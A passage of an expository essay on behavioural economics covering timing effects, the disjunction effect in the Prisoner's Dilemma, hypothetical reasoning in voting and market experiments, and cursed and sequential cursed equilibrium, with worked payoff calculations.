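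The Traveler's Dilemma results contradict both standard theory and the rule from Weber and colleagues, which predict that timing has no effect in a game with one equilibrium. They also contradict general virtual observability, because first movers made lower claims, not higher ones. The trust game results fit the theories in which timing is irrelevant, but not the prediction that trustors who move first will send more.

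Capra and colleagues suggest that moving first makes people think harder about strategy, and cite a 2016 experiment by Stefan Penczynski that found something similar in a hide-and-seek game. If they are right, the effect has little to do with imagining that somebody can see the move. Thinking harder doesn't necessarily earn people more money, either. Against a second mover who claims $6, a first mover earns $6.50 by claiming $5.50, but only $5 by making the equilibrium claim of $4.

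The evidence for a change within individuals is also weaker than it looks. A one-sided test of whether first movers lowered their own claims, the opposite of what the theory predicts, gave p = 0.041; a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The difference between first and second movers is more convincing, although it partly reflects second movers choosing $4 less often than people in the simultaneous game.

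Capra and colleagues think that concern for fairness may have masked any effect of timing in the trust games. The rule that voided small returns could also have helped mask it, because it gave a selfish trustee who expected a transfer reason to return at least twice the amount sent, whoever moved first.

Other evidence suggests that people think differently about hidden past actions and future ones. Camerer describes a matching pennies experiment in which the player who wanted the coins to differ could pick heads or tails, or let a chance device decide. That player was more likely to pick a side when moving first, and to use the device when the other player had already moved. Either way, the player knew equally little about the other's choice. People seem more reluctant to bet on a guess about what somebody has done than on a guess about what somebody will do. Under virtual observability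 we would expect the opposite, because a past action should feel almost as certain as a visible one.

### Cooperating only when the other's move is unknown

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other player does. A player who would defect after seeing the other cooperate, and also after seeing the other defect, should therefore defect without seeing the other's move. This follows from the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, that if you would make the same choice whether or not something is true, you should make that choice without knowing whether it is. If everyone in a group follows the principle, their cooperation rate when they don't know the other player's move must lie between their rates when they know the other cooperated and when they know the other defected.

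Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that people did not treat what they inferred like what they saw. Many defected when they knew the other player had defected and when they knew the other player had cooperated, but cooperated when they did not know the other's move. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* reports that participants played one-shot games against different opponents. In some games, they learned the opponent's choice first and were told this was because a random draw had put them in a "bonus group". *Eristic reasoning* reports a cooperation rate of 37% when participants did not know the opponent's choice.

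The effect doesn't appear every time. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists the results of seven such experiments. On average, 18% of players cooperated with a known defector, 23% with a known cooperator, and 28% when they didn't know the other player's move. In four of the experiments, cooperation was highest when the move was unknown, by 3 to 14 percentage points. In the other three, cooperation when the move was unknown did not exceed the higher of the two known-move rates, as the sure-thing principle requires.

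These players only needed to see that their own best choice was the same whichever action the other had chosen, so they didn't need to infer that action. Shafir and Tversky think that people often fail to consider each possibility in turn when they don't know which one is true. Seeing the other player's move removes one of the possibilities, which makes the comparison easy.

### Votes that people see and votes they imagine

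Some players in the Prisoner's Dilemma may understand the game but care about more than their own money. This can't explain the results of Esponda and Vespa's (2014) experiment in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, because each participant played with two computers.

A jar contains red and blue balls, and the experimenters draw one at random. The participant and the computers then vote on its colour, and the participant earns $2 if the majority is right. The computers can see the ball. They always vote red if it is red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability *q* and red otherwise. The participant knows these rules and the mix of balls in the jar, but cannot see the ball.

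The participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree. They can disagree only if the ball is blue, because both always vote red when it is red. The participant should therefore vote blue even if most of the balls in the jar are red.

Suppose that 70% of the balls are red and *q* is one half. If the participant votes red, the majority is right whenever the ball is red, and when it is blue only if both computers vote blue:

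0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 77.5%.

If the participant votes blue, the majority is still right whenever the ball is red, since both computers vote red. When it is blue, one blue vote from the computers is enough:

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 92.5%.

Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, report that 22% of participants consistently voted the right way in a treatment where everybody voted at the same time, compared with 76% in a treatment where participants saw the computers' votes before choosing.

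Participants never observe the state, the ball's colour, in either treatment. After seeing one red vote and one blue vote, a participant still has to infer from the computers' rules that the ball is blue. Most people can make this inference when they see the votes, but few make it when they have to imagine them. Esponda and Vespa conclude that the mistakes come mainly from difficulty extracting information from hypothetical events.

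Later experiments found the same difficulty in markets. Cohen and Li describe a study by Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2021) of people trading an asset whose price contains information about its value. In one treatment, traders saw the price before deciding. In the other, they submitted an order that would go through only if the price reached some level, so they had to work out in advance what each price would imply. Traders drew better inferences from the price when they had already seen it.

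The difficulty also arises outside games. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) separates two things people have to do when they plan for every possible signal: update on a signal they haven't received, and compare it with the other signals they might receive. A newer version of the paper reports that people perceive hypothetical signals as less informative than signals they have received. A Bayesian would treat both kinds alike, because a signal's meaning doesn't depend on whether it has arrived.

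### Cursed equilibrium

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a model of this error in 2005. In a *cursed equilibrium*, each player correctly predicts how often the others take each action, but ignores the connection between their actions and what they know. Cohen and Li explain the idea with a trading game from the original paper. There are three equally likely states, and trade happens only if both players accept it:

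| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's payoff from trading | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Player 2's payoff from trading | −3 | −1 | 3 |

Without a trade, both get 0. Player 1 can tell whether the state is 3, but can't tell state 1 from state 2. He therefore accepts in states 1 and 2 and declines in state 3. Player 2 can tell whether the state is 1, and declines if it is. Otherwise she knows only that it is 2 or 3, each equally likely.

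Suppose both players decide simultaneously and the state is 2 or 3. Player 2's acceptance matters only if player 1 also accepts, which he does only in state 2. She would then lose 1, so she should decline, and no trade occurs in equilibrium.

A cursed player 2 knows that player 1 accepts half the time, but treats this as if it had nothing to do with the state. She values accepting at

0.5 × (0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3) = 0.5,

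so she accepts. In fact, accepting gives her an average of 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, because trades go through only when she loses. Experiments with similar games find a lot of trade that players should have refused.

Eyster and Rabin also allow players to be partly cursed. If player 2 gives the mistaken calculation a weight of χ and the correct one a weight of 1 − χ, she accepts when

0.5χ − 0.5(1 − χ) ≥ 0, which means χ ≥ 1/2.

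Now suppose player 1 decides first and player 2 sees his decision. If he accepts, she should find it easier to realise that the state isn't 3. But cursed equilibrium predicts the same behaviour as before, because it depends only on the players' strategies and payoffs, which are the same in both versions. Eyster and Rabin recognised that this was implausible.

Cohen and Li's *sequential cursed equilibrium* fixes the problem. At each information set, a player updates her beliefs about the state and the others' actions using everything that has happened so far. She still ignores the connection between the others' actions and their information when she thinks about what might happen. So after seeing player 1 accept, player 2 concludes that the state is 2 and declines.

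| Does anyone trade in state 2? | Simultaneous decisions | Player 2 sees player 1 accept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard equilibrium | No | No |
| Cursed equilibrium | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential cursed equilibrium | Yes | No |

Only sequential cursed equilibrium predicts a difference between the two versions, and it correctly predicts the direction of that difference in the voting experiment. It doesn't fit every participant, because 22% voted correctly when the votes were simultaneous and 24% still voted incorrectly when they could see the votes. Cohen and Li allow for such variation with a partly cursed version of the equilibrium, like the one above.

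Sequential cursed equilibrium also removes an odd distinction between states and actions. Suppose a third player, who gets the same payoff whatever happens, chooses among the three states at random. The other two players are in the same position as before, but cursed equilibrium now predicts no trade. Its players can neglect only what others know about chance events, and the game no longer has any. Sequential cursed equilibrium predicts the same trade whether the hidden fact is a state or an action.

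People in this model can regret a choice as soon as they see its result. Cohen and Li take their example from Groucho Marx, who reportedly didn't want to belong to any club that would have him as a member. Suppose that membership of a club would be worth −2 to him with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3, and that the club accepts him only in the first case. He knows that it accepts a third of the time, but treats this as unrelated to its quality. Applying therefore seems to be worth

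1/3 × (1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 2) = 2/9.

A man applies to a club, planning to stay if it accepts him. When it does, he realises what this means and resigns, although he loses something by resigning. Before applying, he could have worked out everything he learns from the acceptance letter.

In a competing extension of cursed equilibrium by Meng-Jhang Fong, Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey, players are slow to learn about each other's private information even from actions they see. This model predicts no difference between the two versions of the trading game, so it doesn't explain why seeing the votes helped people so much. All these models assume that people correctly predict the overall frequency of others' actions, which is a lot to expect of first-time players. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) drops that assumption and keeps only the mistaken way of responding to beliefs.

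### Comparing the explanations

Concern for others can explain a good deal of cooperation, but not why people cooperate more when they don't know the other player's move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Wärneryd's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who adds *w* times the other's payoff to her own cooperates with a known cooperator if 2 + 2*w* ≥ 3, and with a known defector if 3*w* ≥ 1 + *w*. Both conditions simplify to *w* ≥ 1/2, so she makes the same choice whether or not she knows the other's move. Repaying kindness doesn't explain the pattern either, because a player who does so would cooperate with a known cooperator.

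Concern for others could explain the disjunction effect only if it grew when the other player's move was unknown. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) offers evidence that it does. The study fitted a model in which a person accumulates reasons for each option until one wins, and one option may have a head start. Differences in the head start for cooperation accounted for a substantial part of the effect. This helps locate the effect within the decision process, but it does not explain why not knowing the other's move should give cooperation a head start.

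People who think magically act as if their choice could influence the other player's. This explains why they would cooperate when they don't know the other player's move and defect once they do, since they can't influence a move they already know. The predictions depend on the kind of influence they imagine. If they imagine that the other player will copy them, they should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and claim $8 in the Traveler's Dilemma. If they imagine that the other player will see their move and make the best reply, as in general virtual observability, they should still claim $8 but defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The low claims of first movers in California count against both versions.

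*Evidential Equilibria in Static Games* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2012) proposes instead that people treat their own choices as evidence of what similar people will do. They can do this without believing that their choices influence anyone else's. The proposal also explains why people cooperate less when they know the other player's move, since their own choice then gives them no further evidence about it. Likewise, an evidential decision theorist who can see what is in the boxes in Newcomb's problem learns nothing more about their contents from her choice.

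Beliefs do vary with choices in this way. Dhami and al-Nowaihi report that people who cooperate put the probability that others will cooperate at 60–70%, while people who defect put the probability that others will defect at 60–70%. But these beliefs are not far enough apart to justify cooperating with the payoffs above. Let a be the probability that the other cooperates if I do, and b the probability that the other cooperates if I defect. Cooperating is better news than defecting if

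2a > 3b + (1 − b), which means a − b > 1/2.

The reported beliefs imply a difference of only 20 to 40 percentage points. These beliefs come from different people and experiments, so this is a rough test. Evidential reasoning could still support cooperation in games where defecting is less tempting.

The beliefs may be reasonable. A person who thinks every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100% is equally likely should, by Bayes' rule, raise her estimate from 50% to about 67% after seeing one person cooperate, even if the only choice she has seen is her own. It may be a mistake, though, to cooperate *in order* to obtain this evidence. The correlation could also arise because people who already expect cooperation want to repay it.

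Evidential reasoning doesn't explain the effects of timing, since the first mover is as similar to the second as the second is to the first. It also can't explain the voting experiment, because the computers followed fixed rules that the participants knew, so participants had no reason to treat their own votes as evidence about the computers. They also had no reason to care about the computers' welfare.

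That experiment is the strongest evidence that hypotheticals are difficult in themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this difficulty can explain why people fail to notice that defecting pays more in both cases, but explaining why they choose to cooperate also requires one of the other explanations. The difficulty also seems hard to remove with practice. Cohen and Li report that 40 rounds of detailed feedback raised the share of participants who voted correctly in the simultaneous treatment from 22% to only 50%. In another treatment, participants first played 90 rounds in which they saw the computers' votes before voting. When they then had to vote without seeing them, the share who voted correctly fell by about 54 percentage points.
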